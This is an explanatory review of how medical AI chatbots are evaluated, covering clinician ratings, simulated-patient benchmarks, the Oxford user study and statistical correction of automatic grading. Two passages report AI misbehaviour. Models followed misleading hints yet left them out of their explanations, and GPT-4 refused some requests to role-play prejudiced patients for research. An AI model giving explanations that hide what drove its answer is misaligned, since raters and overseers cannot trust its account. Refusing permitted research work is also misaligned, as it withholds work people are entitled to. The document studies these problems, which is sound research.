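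The physicians' rankings of the models depended on more than the diagnosis, which is all that the DiagnosisArena benchmark scores. Clinical acceptability, meaning whether a doctor could safely act on the answer, had the largest effect on the rankings. The logic of the questioning came next, ahead of diagnostic accuracy. To find out which qualities were missing from the benchmark, the researchers shuffled the models' scores on one quality 10,000 times and counted how often the physicians' ranking moved close to the benchmark's. This happened 8,065 times for clinical acceptability and 7,143 times for the logic of the questioning but, as would be expected, only 147 times for diagnostic accuracy.

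In one rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right disease, which would earn full marks on a benchmark, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis. Similarly, a model could name Anna's clot without asking about her flight or requesting a scan. Physicians have good reason to mark such answers down, because a lucky guess is unlikely to help the next patient. But they may also mark down sound reasoning because it is unfamiliar, and a low rating alone doesn't show whether the reasoning was bad or just unfamiliar.

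The judges also disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking.

### Rating answers to everyday health questions

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long competition at a US university in late 2024. Thirty-four students and staff put real or invented health concerns to one of four models and submitted 212 answers. Nine board-certified physicians rated the answers, with only one physician rating each.

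The paper reports that physicians considered about 76% of the answers accurate. An answer counted as accurate if its validity score was at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means "average" on the rating form. Only about 56% of the answers scored 4 or 5 for validity. About a third scored 3 or higher for potential harm, so at least 9% of all the answers must have counted as both accurate and potentially harmful.

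The competition also gave participants a reason to look for extreme answers. The researchers awarded prizes for the eight highest-rated submissions and another $1,000 for the submissions that physicians considered most harmful. The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a good answer. Most participants also came from computing departments, and two-thirds of the answers came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old.

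Seven other medical professionals then compared pairs of answers without knowing how each had been produced. They were one board-certified physician, two doctors in specialty training and four medical students. Each pair contained a model's original answer and one that the same model had written with access to medical school teaching materials. The evaluators preferred Gemini's original answer in 136 of 140 pairs, but this doesn't show that the original answers were more accurate.

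In interviews afterwards, all seven thought that models could help patients understand their health, but all worried about errors and over-reliance. One resident feared that a model might alarm a patient needlessly by mentioning a possible but unlikely disease. Most of the seven thought that specific questions got better answers, and the physicians' ratings partly supported this. Questions of 60 to 250 characters had a median validity score of 4, compared with 2 for the shortest questions and 3 for questions longer than 250 characters.

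The interviews are useful for finding risks that a score might miss, such as patients typing their names and medical details into a chatbot, but they can't show how common these risks are.

### Why ratings can mislead

People can find a wrong answer convincing if it is well written. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded the accuracy of answers by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to questions from a telemedicine site. Lay participants then rated a mixture of these answers and the site's own doctors' answers, without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of the more accurate AI answers 4.26, the less accurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85.

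The answers were of similar length, so length does not explain these ratings. Clarity might explain them, because participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some doctors had written hurriedly and made spelling mistakes. Participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) also described AI answers as simpler and better structured than professionals' answers, and the objective tone increased their trust. GPT-3's error rate is out of date, but newer models write even more fluently, so their mistakes are probably at least as convincing.

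A plausible explanation can also hide the real reason for an answer. Afolabi and colleagues gave their three models 100 exam questions, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose the option the hint suggested 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. Someone rating an explanation that left out the hint could not have known what caused the error.

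Most lay raters cannot check the facts in an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about medicine, mathematics or gardening. Adding confidence labels or sources to an answer slightly changed people's opinions of the chatbot, but only until they learned whether the answer was correct. Interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence label meant. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

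Even clinicians tend to prefer longer answers, but it is less clear that length itself is the reason. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded choices between two models' answers by more than 736 clinicians. The chosen answers were systematically longer. In about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, clinicians rated the answer they chose no more harmless than the other in 46% of cases, and no more accurate in 39%.

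Many of these cases were ties, which weakens Elhassan and colleagues' argument that preference is a poor guide to safety. If both answers about Anna's leg tell her to see a doctor today, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. The winning answer was less harmless in only 4% of cases and less accurate in 2%. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices only slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues treat completeness as a surface feature, but an answer that doesn't warn Anna about breathlessness is both incomplete and less safe.

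*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,571 choices by 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. When the researchers also accounted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text and lists did. Length may still matter, because if some models always write more, the analysis can attribute to the model an advantage that came from its longer answers.

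The number of raters matters as well. In the forum study, the reliability of the five physicians' average ratings was 0.49, where 1 would mean that differences in the averages reflected only real differences between answers. For an average of *k* raters with reliability *R*, the reliability of a single rater is:

single-rater reliability = *R* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *R*) = 0.49 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.49) ≈ 0.16

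By the same formula, averaging the ratings of about 21 such physicians would give a reliability of 0.8. In the competition, one physician rated each answer, so a single score is weak evidence about that answer. Averages over all 212 answers are steadier, but they still depend on how strict the nine physicians were.

Raters may also be reluctant, out of politeness, to criticise a tool if the researchers built it, paid them or are in the room. None of the three rating studies above measured this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Asking raters to choose between two unlabelled answers reduces the problem because neither is the obviously polite choice. Question wording can also help. Mingole and colleagues asked about benefits and harms in the same question, which made it easy to mention both.

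Knowing that AI wrote an answer can lower the rating it gets. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew the source rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers, while the ratings of six other physicians who did not know the source showed no significant difference. Some of the gap may reflect the individual standards of the physicians in each group, but the result is still a good reason to hide the source from raters.

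### What ratings are good for

Ratings are the natural way to measure clarity, comfort and willingness to use a tool, because these depend on the user's own experience. In the forum study, for example, lay people tended to rate ChatGPT's answers as harder to understand when physicians considered them more complete (a correlation of −0.38), which physicians could easily have missed. But people can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it, so researchers should also ask participants to explain the advice in their own words.

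Clinicians are also well placed to judge whether a tool fits their work. In the study by Wu and colleagues, clinicians gave 153 reasons for their choices, of which about a third concerned depth and detail and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Only about a fifth of their questions were about cases and diagnoses, and about a third were about treatment and guidelines, so testing only diagnosis would miss most of what they asked.

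To test whether ratings agree with accuracy, researchers need to know which answers are right. Shekar and colleagues had physicians grade the answers first, then compared lay ratings of the better and worse ones. Warren and colleagues asked for ratings before and after revealing whether the answer was correct. Clinicians can score accuracy and potential harm separately from overall preference, as they did for Elhassan and colleagues. Preferably, they should have a reference diagnosis when they do this.

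A study should also record what people decide. Suppose 100 lay participants read about Anna's leg. Half see an answer that mentions a possible clot and tells her to see a doctor today, and half see an equally fluent answer that calls it a strain. The two groups might rate their answers 4.2 and 4.1 for trust, while 80% of the first group and 30% of the second choose same-day care. Someone who saw only the ratings would think the two answers were about equally good. The researchers would have to correct the dangerous advice before anyone left the study.

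## Can simulated patients replace real ones?

Simulated patients are cheap and available by the thousand, and testing a model on them avoids showing real people dangerous advice that researchers then have to correct. But in the most direct comparison so far, results with simulated patients poorly predicted results with real people.

### How a simulated consultation works

Researchers start the test by dividing a case file into parts. For Anna, one part would contain what she could tell a doctor, such as the sore calf, the flight and the pill. Another would contain the calf measurement and the ultrasound result, and a third would contain the reference diagnosis.

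One language model receives the first part, with instructions to speak as Anna in everyday words and to mention the flight only when asked about travel. The model under test plays the doctor and has no access to the file. It asks questions, and when it requests a scan, another program supplies the result. Once it has enough information or runs out of turns, it names a diagnosis, which a grading model compares with the reference diagnosis.

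*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) gave each of these four roles to a separate language model. GPT-4 turned exam questions into case files, and the researchers checked each file by hand. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes AgentClinic, with a limit of 20 turns.

### What models lose in conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar test, CRAFT-MD, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. They gave the models 2,000 vignettes, mostly from MedQA, each in four forms. Each model had to diagnose the case once with four answer options and once without.

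| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation in which it could ask questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4 scored about 19 points lower with answer options, and 22 lower without, when it had to interview the patient. The summary, which contained only what the patient had revealed, recovered just four of the 19 points. Most of the loss therefore probably came from facts that GPT-4 never obtained rather than from difficulty piecing together a long chat. The three other models in the comparison also did worse in conversation, and *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found the same pattern with questions from neurosurgery board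 exams.

Removing the answer options lowered accuracy even more than the conversation did, but part of that drop came from how answers were scored. Dermatologists found that some of the public skin cases fitted several diagnoses without the options, so a reasonable answer could be marked wrong.

In AgentClinic, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of 215 exam-based cases correctly, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 62%. The models' MedQA scores only weakly predicted these results. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the conversation limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 25%. Its accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 as the patient and 46% with Mixtral, but with 215 cases, differences this small could be due to chance. Still, scores from two simulated tests are comparable only if the turn limit and the patient model are the same.

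### Questions the case file cannot answer

A simulated patient has only the information in its case file, so researchers need a rule for how it should answer questions the file doesn't cover, such as whether the leg feels warm, which a real patient would know.

When asked about something missing from the patient's file, the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD sometimes said that it had no information and sometimes denied having the symptom. A denial can mislead the doctor model. For example, if the file did not mention a family history of blood clots and the simulated patient said there was none, a clot would seem less likely. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may make models look less accurate than they are.

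The Gatekeeper in Microsoft's test on hard cases invents a plausible result when the case file doesn't contain one. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) object in *MeDxAgent* that a program given the diagnosis can leak it through the results it invents. Their simulated patient is not given the diagnosis, and it answers "I don't know" whenever the file doesn't contain the answer.

The test covered 4,421 cases. With GPT-4o as the doctor, a simple system scored 47.1%. The full system, which adds programs that summarise the conversation, consult a panel of simulated specialists and look for missing evidence, scored 57.4%. GPT-4o scored 66.8% when it received the whole case at once. The simple system was about 20 points below that, a drop close to GPT-4's in CRAFT-MD.

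Sanghvi and colleagues admit that their rule makes the patients less realistic, because real people rarely say "I don't know" repeatedly. The rule may also give the doctor model a clue. The model is instructed to try a different line of questioning after an "I don't know", so its questions can reveal which topics the case writer chose to record. Microsoft's researchers had started inventing missing results to remove this clue. Neither rule is clearly better, and both affect the score.

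### The Oxford comparison with real people

Bean and colleagues reran their Oxford experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. Using instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD, they told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It chatted with one of the three models from the main study until it had answered the same two questions as the participants: where to seek care and which conditions were relevant. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

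The simulated users chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. The human participants did so in less than 44.2% and 34.5%, so the simulation overestimated their performance by at least 13 percentage points on disposition and 26 on conditions. On average, the simulated users chose the right disposition about as often as the three models did alone (56.3%), while the human participants scored about 12 points lower than the models. One likely reason is that GPT-4o cannot set aside its medical knowledge just because a prompt tells it to.

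The simulated users also behaved too much alike. For disposition, all ten runs were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, whereas real people given the same scenario and model disagreed with each other. The 300 conversations therefore contain much less information than 300 independent ones would. Bean and colleagues' margin of error of 5.6 points for the 57.3% treats every conversation as independent. If ten identical runs count as roughly one, the margin is about 18 points.

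Even if simulated users are too accurate on average, they might still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as people. To test this, the researchers plotted human accuracy against simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios for each model and fitted a straight line. The slope is the average number of points human accuracy rises for each point of simulated accuracy.

| Model that gave the advice | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
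|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

If simulated users were good stand-ins, the slope would be close to 1. The simulated disposition scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that people were about 33 percentage points more accurate on the scenarios that the simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. The relationship is weak but real for GPT-4o, while the data for the other two models are also compatible with no relationship.

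A slope near zero means that real people were no better at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated users did well than in those where they did badly. A developer who used the simulation to find the scenarios that confuse people would have done about as well by picking at random.

The slopes are uncertain because there are only ten scenarios per model, but every interval in the table excludes 1. Random error in the human scores can't explain the flat lines either, because it makes a slope less certain without biasing it towards zero.

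The experiment's evidence is narrower than its conclusion might suggest. It tested only one simulator, from 2024, whose instructions did not ask it to forget or leave out anything. It also compared results across scenarios rather than across models. People did about equally well with all three models, so the experiment could not show whether a simulation would identify the model that helps people most.

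### Adding forgetfulness and confusion

Later simulators try to imitate the ways in which patients communicate badly. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, describe six kinds of what they call communication noise:

- poor memory
- limited understanding of medical terms
- strong emotion
- rambling
- withholding embarrassing facts
- fixed ideas, such as a diagnosis found online

Each kind has five levels of severity, from none to extreme. A simulated Anna with a poor memory might say that her leg has hurt since last week, or maybe Tuesday.

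A model instructed to sound confused may also invent symptoms. VeriSim therefore splits each reply into separate medical claims and checks them against the patient's record and a medical database. If a claim has no support, the simulator writes a new reply. This check reduced the rate of invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%.

Mansouri and colleagues tested seven open models on 300 cases, once with ideal simulated patients and once with patients who had two kinds of noise. Every model did worse with the noisy patients. The best, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34% to 55% longer. Failures most often happened because the patient's tangents misled the doctor model. For example, a patient with pneumonia who talks about a family trip may steer the model towards infections that people catch abroad.

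Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, found a smaller drop in accuracy. Their benchmark, MAQuE, has about 3,000 simulated patients. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 57.6% of them correctly when they answered plainly. Its accuracy fell to 56.8% when they could reveal at most three facts per reply, to 52.0% when they also spoke vaguely, and to 51.4% when they also misremembered things or became upset.

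Accuracy fell by six points in one benchmark and 15 to 25 in the other. The gap may partly reflect the different models, but it also depends on how much difficulty the researchers built in. Mansouri and colleagues found that a single kind of noise lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and they chose two kinds because one seemed too easy and three made the patients less realistic. They based each kind on medical research but did not measure how often real patients show it at each level. Their result is good evidence that these models are fragile, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy the models would lose with real patients.

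Language models can also refuse to play difficult patients. Schmidgall and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to play patients with various prejudices, such as distrust of the doctor because of the doctor's gender. In the tests on gender, GPT-4 explicitly refused 25 times in 215 dialogues.

### Do simulated patients talk like people?

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models with human actors who had played patients in 21 recorded interviews about respiratory complaints. They kept the clinicians' 1,095 questions and remarks word for word and had each model write the patient's replies.

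Most of the models conveyed much the same content as the actors, but every model's replies stayed closer than the actors' to the wording and topic of the question. All the models used fewer fillers such as "um", and on average they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the actors' average of 13 words per reply, while Mixtral averaged 90.

A patient who always answers the question is easier to interview than one who wanders off topic, so these habits may make the model under test look better than it is. The researchers could not measure this effect, because the clinicians' questions were fixed and nobody made a diagnosis. They also did not check their automatic measures against human judgement. Patient actors probably describe symptoms more clearly than real patients do, so a simulator could match the actors perfectly and still be too easy to interview.

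In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in simulators of people with depression built to train counsellors. The simulated patients wrote longer messages than the people in the reference conversations and varied less from one patient to another. They also improved too fast, beginning to move on from their original problem after about three turns, whereas more than 40% of the people were still stuck on theirs after 16. The benchmark's ranking of simulators closely matched the preferences of 20 mental health professionals (κ = 0.82). However, many of the reference conversations came from actors or paid volunteers.

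### What simulation is good for

The strongest argument for simulation is that it allows tests that would be impractical with people. Johri and colleagues estimate that CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 16 hours of checking by experts. They estimate that the same test with human testers would take 500 hours of playing patients and 650 hours of expert evaluation. Much of the saving in expert time comes from having experts check only a sample. Dermatologists reviewed 180 conversations and agreed with the automatic grader 93% of the time.

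Because simulated patients cost little, researchers can compare many versions of a system. Sanghvi and colleagues had the doctor model use its list of possible diagnoses to choose its questions, and tested three starting points for this on 4,421 cases each. Accuracy was 34.7% when the model started at the second turn, apparently because it fixed on weak early guesses, and 52.8% when it started at the tenth. A trial with real patients could hardly test even one starting point on that many cases.

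Simulation can also separate skills, such as questioning and diagnosis, that a single score combines. In MAQuE's main test, GPT-5 made every final diagnosis and the models under test only asked the questions. GPT-5's accuracy was 55.5% when DeepSeek-V3 asked about five questions per patient, and 65.0% when Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, asked about ten.

Simulated patients are also useful for testing dangerous cases. The Boston study of AMIE had no emergencies to test, but researchers can test a model on a simulated Anna with a clot a thousand times without risk to anyone. If the model misses the clot even though she answers every question correctly, it will probably miss it in real patients too. Finding the clot every time is weaker evidence of how the model would do with real patients, because a real Anna may never mention the flight.

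### What validation would have to show

Most researchers validate a simulator by asking experts whether it seems realistic. For *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain care to patients leaving hospital, two emergency physicians talked with 48 simulated patients and rated how well each fitted its assigned personality, education and memory. These ratings show whether the simulator follows its instructions, but not whether real patients would leave out the same facts.

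Realism scores can also miss serious faults. VeriSim's patients scored 4.18 out of 5 for realism without fact-checking and 4.05 with it, although the unchecked patients invented symptoms far more often. Language models are even less dependable judges of realism. *PatientHub* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated patients, warns that the models' scores can agree only weakly with experts' ratings or even reverse them.

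A better validation would give the same cases and models to people and to simulated users, as the Oxford team did. It would then check whether the simulated users roughly match people in average accuracy, in how often they disagree with each other, and in which cases they find hard. It would also check whether their first messages leave out the same kinds of details that people leave out. About half of the sampled Oxford participants left such details out of their first messages.

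The most useful evidence for developers would show that improvements carry over from simulated users to real people. For example, a new interview style that helps simulated users by ten points would help real people by a similar amount. None of the studies above tested this.

The comparison also has to include the patient's final decision. CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic, VeriSim, MeDxAgent and MAQuE all score the doctor model's diagnosis, and the simulated patient makes no decision. In the Oxford study, people often omitted relevant conditions from their final answers even though the model had named them. A simulator that reproduced every omission and misunderstanding in the chat would still miss this problem unless it also had to decide what to do.

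No simulator could match human results exactly, because even a second group of people would score somewhat differently from the first. A fair target is to predict people's results about as well as half of the participants' results predict the other half's. Researchers should also test the simulator on cases they did not use to adjust it. Bean and colleagues have published their conversations and ten scenarios, so other teams could tune a simulator on some scenarios and test it on the rest, although ten are too few to do this well. They would need to repeat the check whenever a new model plays the patient, since it may be even harder to stop a newer model from using medical knowledge the patient wouldn't have.

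## Why do the two kinds of evidence differ, and how can they be reported together?

In the Oxford study, three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition far more often than people using them did. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) trace gaps like this one to assumptions that benchmark designers leave unstated (*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*).

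### Task and outcome assumptions

A benchmark score predicts how well a model will do in use only if the test resembles real use in the ways that matter. Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions behind such predictions by the data needed to check them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would. Researchers can test these by collecting real conversations and remove them by building a better benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that users accept the model's answer, or that health workers' approval of a tool means that it improves their decisions. Testing these also requires data on what people do after the conversation.

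Giving a model Anna's vignette, including the flight, involves a task assumption. Counting the model's list as correct when the clot is third involves an outcome assumption, because Anna might still believe the first diagnosis.

Raman and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether benchmark conversations differ from real ones. They note that passing it is necessary but not sufficient to show that a benchmark matches real use. With only a few dozen chats, a benchmark could easily pass because the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

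### How the Oxford gap splits

Raman and colleagues applied their scheme to the Oxford results on naming conditions, changing one assumption at a time.

| Who wrote the messages, and whose answer counts | Accuracy | Points lost | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full vignette, model's answer | 95% | | |
| Patients' own wording in one message, model's answer | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Patients' own wording in a conversation, model's answer | 64% | 19 | Task |
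| Conversation, person's final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and that the rest needs experiments with people.

The 19-point loss is surprising because a longer conversation should give the model more facts. One possible reason is that some users asked mostly closed questions, but Raman and colleagues did not test this.

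The 64% is also slightly lower than the figures in the Oxford paper, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of conversations, an average of 68.6%. The cause is uncertain because Raman and colleagues don't explain how they scored the 64%. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every condition mentioned in a conversation, and counted it as a success if any of them was relevant. A stricter match, or a score based only on the model's last reply, would give a lower figure. If 68.6% is used instead of 64%, the task steps lose about 26 points and the outcome step about 34, so the overall result changes little.

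The order of the steps matters more. Suppose people adopt a correct suggestion 53% of the time (34 ÷ 64), whether the model worked from a full vignette or from a patient's messages. If the outcome step comes first, accuracy falls 45 points, from 95% to about 50%, and the task steps then lower it by only 16 points. The task steps' share of the gap drops from a half to about a quarter with the same data. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each part depends on the order, but say that the task total does not. That is true only if the outcome step always comes last. They present the numbers as an illustration from one study, and the claim that the task steps account for half the gap should be read the same way.

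### Mentioned, then adopted

The outcome step is easier to understand as a product:

share of people with a relevant final answer ≈ share of chats in which the model mentions a relevant condition × share of those chats in which the person adopts it

The Oxford figures imply that people adopted a relevant suggestion about half the time (34.5% ÷ 68.6% ≈ 50%). The true rate was probably lower, because 34.5% is an upper limit for all three groups and some people will have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. If 15% of the people who received no relevant suggestion still named a relevant condition, the adoption rate would be about 43%.

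The mention rate and the adoption rate are also linked. Models probably mention the right condition more often in easy cases, where people are also more willing to believe it. A better model would add mentions mostly in hard cases, so multiplying its higher mention rate by the old adoption rate would probably overestimate its benefit. Even by this calculation, if the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of chats and people had still adopted it in half of those, about 47% of users would have succeeded, roughly the same as the control group without a chatbot.

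A model can also do well at one step and badly at the next:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in the chat | Relevant conditions per user's final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

Command R+ ranked last when tested without users, first in its chats with users, and last again in the answers those users wrote down. Some of this may be chance, since the margins of error on the chat figures are about six points. But a developer who chose a model by its results at any single step could easily have chosen the wrong one.

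Raman and colleagues' breakdown covers only diagnosis. On disposition the gap was smaller, mainly because the models alone were already often wrong.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish their assumptions in a short form called a BenchmarkCard. The designers fill it in once, and a hospital or app developer then notes whether each answer holds in their own setting. The table summarizes the card for the test in which the models answered the Oxford vignettes alone.

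| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold when patients use a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Measuring how well models identify conditions and dispositions | Patients use the model as a medical assistant |
| Who wrote the cases? | Three physicians, with four others reviewing | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partially, because patients may omit or misreport it |
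| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No, there is a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What outcome is measured? | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on whether users accept its answer |

The card has no question about scoring, and it should record how many conditions a model may list and who decides whether a listed condition counts as a match. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards change how anyone uses a benchmark.

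The cards are the starting point for what they call staged evaluation, which has five steps:

1. Run the benchmark and compare its card with the intended use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions that may not hold, such as a sample of real patients' messages.
3. Measure how much accuracy drops, and improve the model until the drop is small.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by importance, using expert knowledge and earlier research.
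5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

For a chatbot like the Oxford ones, the last step would be to measure how often patients follow its advice on where to seek care. If they nearly always do, researchers can score the advice itself. Otherwise, researchers have to score the patients' decisions or change the product, for example by adding reminders. They should measure how often patients follow good and bad advice separately, because always following the advice is safe only when it is right.

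McKinney and colleagues describe a similar progression, from tests on past data to randomised comparison with routine care. In the middle stage, silent deployment, a model answers real cases as they arrive but its answers don't affect care. This can test task assumptions about which patients turn up and what their records contain, without putting patients at risk.

### Objections to staged evaluation

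Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that testing assumptions is expensive. They argue that a few samples from the intended setting are enough to test task assumptions, that expert knowledge can settle some other assumptions, and that verifying an assumption makes later testing cheaper. This seems optimistic, because a few samples can't verify much and each remaining assumption about outcomes may need its own trial.

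Another objection is that benchmarks have served machine learning well, so they should work for healthcare too. Raman and colleagues answer that a coding test can closely reproduce the conditions of real use, while no fixed test can fully capture how patients behave. Some critics also think the cards would only record what practitioners already know. Raman and colleagues reply that people from many backgrounds use the same model for different purposes. Even someone who knows that patients write differently from doctors may not know whether this matters more than the change from a single message to a conversation.

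A fourth objection is that the paperwork would do little to help regulators. Raman and colleagues argue that the cards would help regulators see when a benchmark result is valid and who should be liable. They also point to drug trials, where regulators accept substitutes for the final outcome if researchers have validated them.

Medicine needs proper evaluation however capable the models are, so better models won't make it unnecessary. They might still shrink the gap between benchmark and user-study results. SymptomAI's test of newer Gemini models on saved conversations is weak evidence that the gap won't shrink by itself, but only a study with users can settle the question.

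### Does the test measure diagnosis?

These assumptions rest on an older idea from psychological testing called construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists needed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and diagnostic ability can't be observed directly either.

There are several ways to check whether a test measures diagnostic ability. A diagnostic benchmark should cover all the important parts of diagnosis, so one that always supplies the patient's history leaves out history-taking. Models should rank similarly on different diagnostic benchmarks, and less similarly on tests of other abilities. Scores should also predict performance in real use. The Oxford team tested this by comparing exam scores with users' results, and MedQA scores predicted those results poorly.

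Benchmark designers often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading computer science conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers all subjects, so the figures for medical benchmarks may differ.

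In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the user study's senior author, links its result to this work, saying that "many evaluations fail to measure what they claim to measure".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used data from 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. Model rankings on capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", were often no more alike than rankings on benchmarks with different labels. In some cases, rankings were more alike on benchmarks with the same answer format than on benchmarks of the same ability. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. A medical benchmark could likewise mostly measure general ability. Researchers could check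 whether it ranks models differently from a general reasoning test. If it doesn't, a high score is poor evidence of any particular skill in diagnosis.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a more careful definition of what it aims to measure, which is evidence-based clinical reasoning. It tests this separately through guideline knowledge, standardised scenarios and scenarios built from laboratory records. The paper also says that the scores are not evidence of clinical effectiveness.

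### Correcting automatic grades with a few human ones

A paper that reports both kinds of test may have thousands of answers to grade, too many for doctors to read. Language models can grade them, but *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which assembled 9,217 graded answers from 160 clinicians, found that leading models often disagreed with physicians and with each other. Training a grader on a small number of physicians' examples made its scores about as consistent as physicians'.

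Another method keeps the grader and corrects its average. Boyeau (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describes the idea: a few human grades show how biased the automatic ones are, and researchers subtract that bias from the average over the large set. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

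corrected average = automatic average on the large set − (automatic average − human average on the small set)

Suppose a model has answered 2,200 cases. Doctors grade 200 answers chosen at random, and an automatic grader marks all 2,200. The grader accepts 78% of the other 2,000. Among the 200, it accepts 160 and the doctors accept 140, so its acceptance rate is ten percentage points too high. The corrected accuracy is 78 − 10 = 68%.

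The margin of error has one part for the grader's errors on the small set of *n* answers and one for the large set of *N* answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the grader's errors ÷ *n* + variance of the grader's marks ÷ *N*)

If the grader wrongly accepted 24 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected four, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.13 ÷ 200 + 0.17 ÷ 2,000), or about 5.3 percentage points.

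| Grades used | Estimated accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' 200 grades only | 70% | 6.4 points |
| Automatic grades only | 78% | 1.8 points |
| Both, with the correction | 68% | 5.3 points |

The automatic grades alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The corrected interval is a little narrower than the one from the doctors' grades alone, as if the doctors had graded about 285 answers instead of 200. The benefit can be larger, as in an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues where the method needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

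*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running significance tests on uncorrected automatic scores, even when the grader agrees closely with people. In simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a very consistent grader has little random error to hide a small constant bias. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, the correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between human and automatic scores is at least 0.4, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. The squared correlation in the example above is 0.43.

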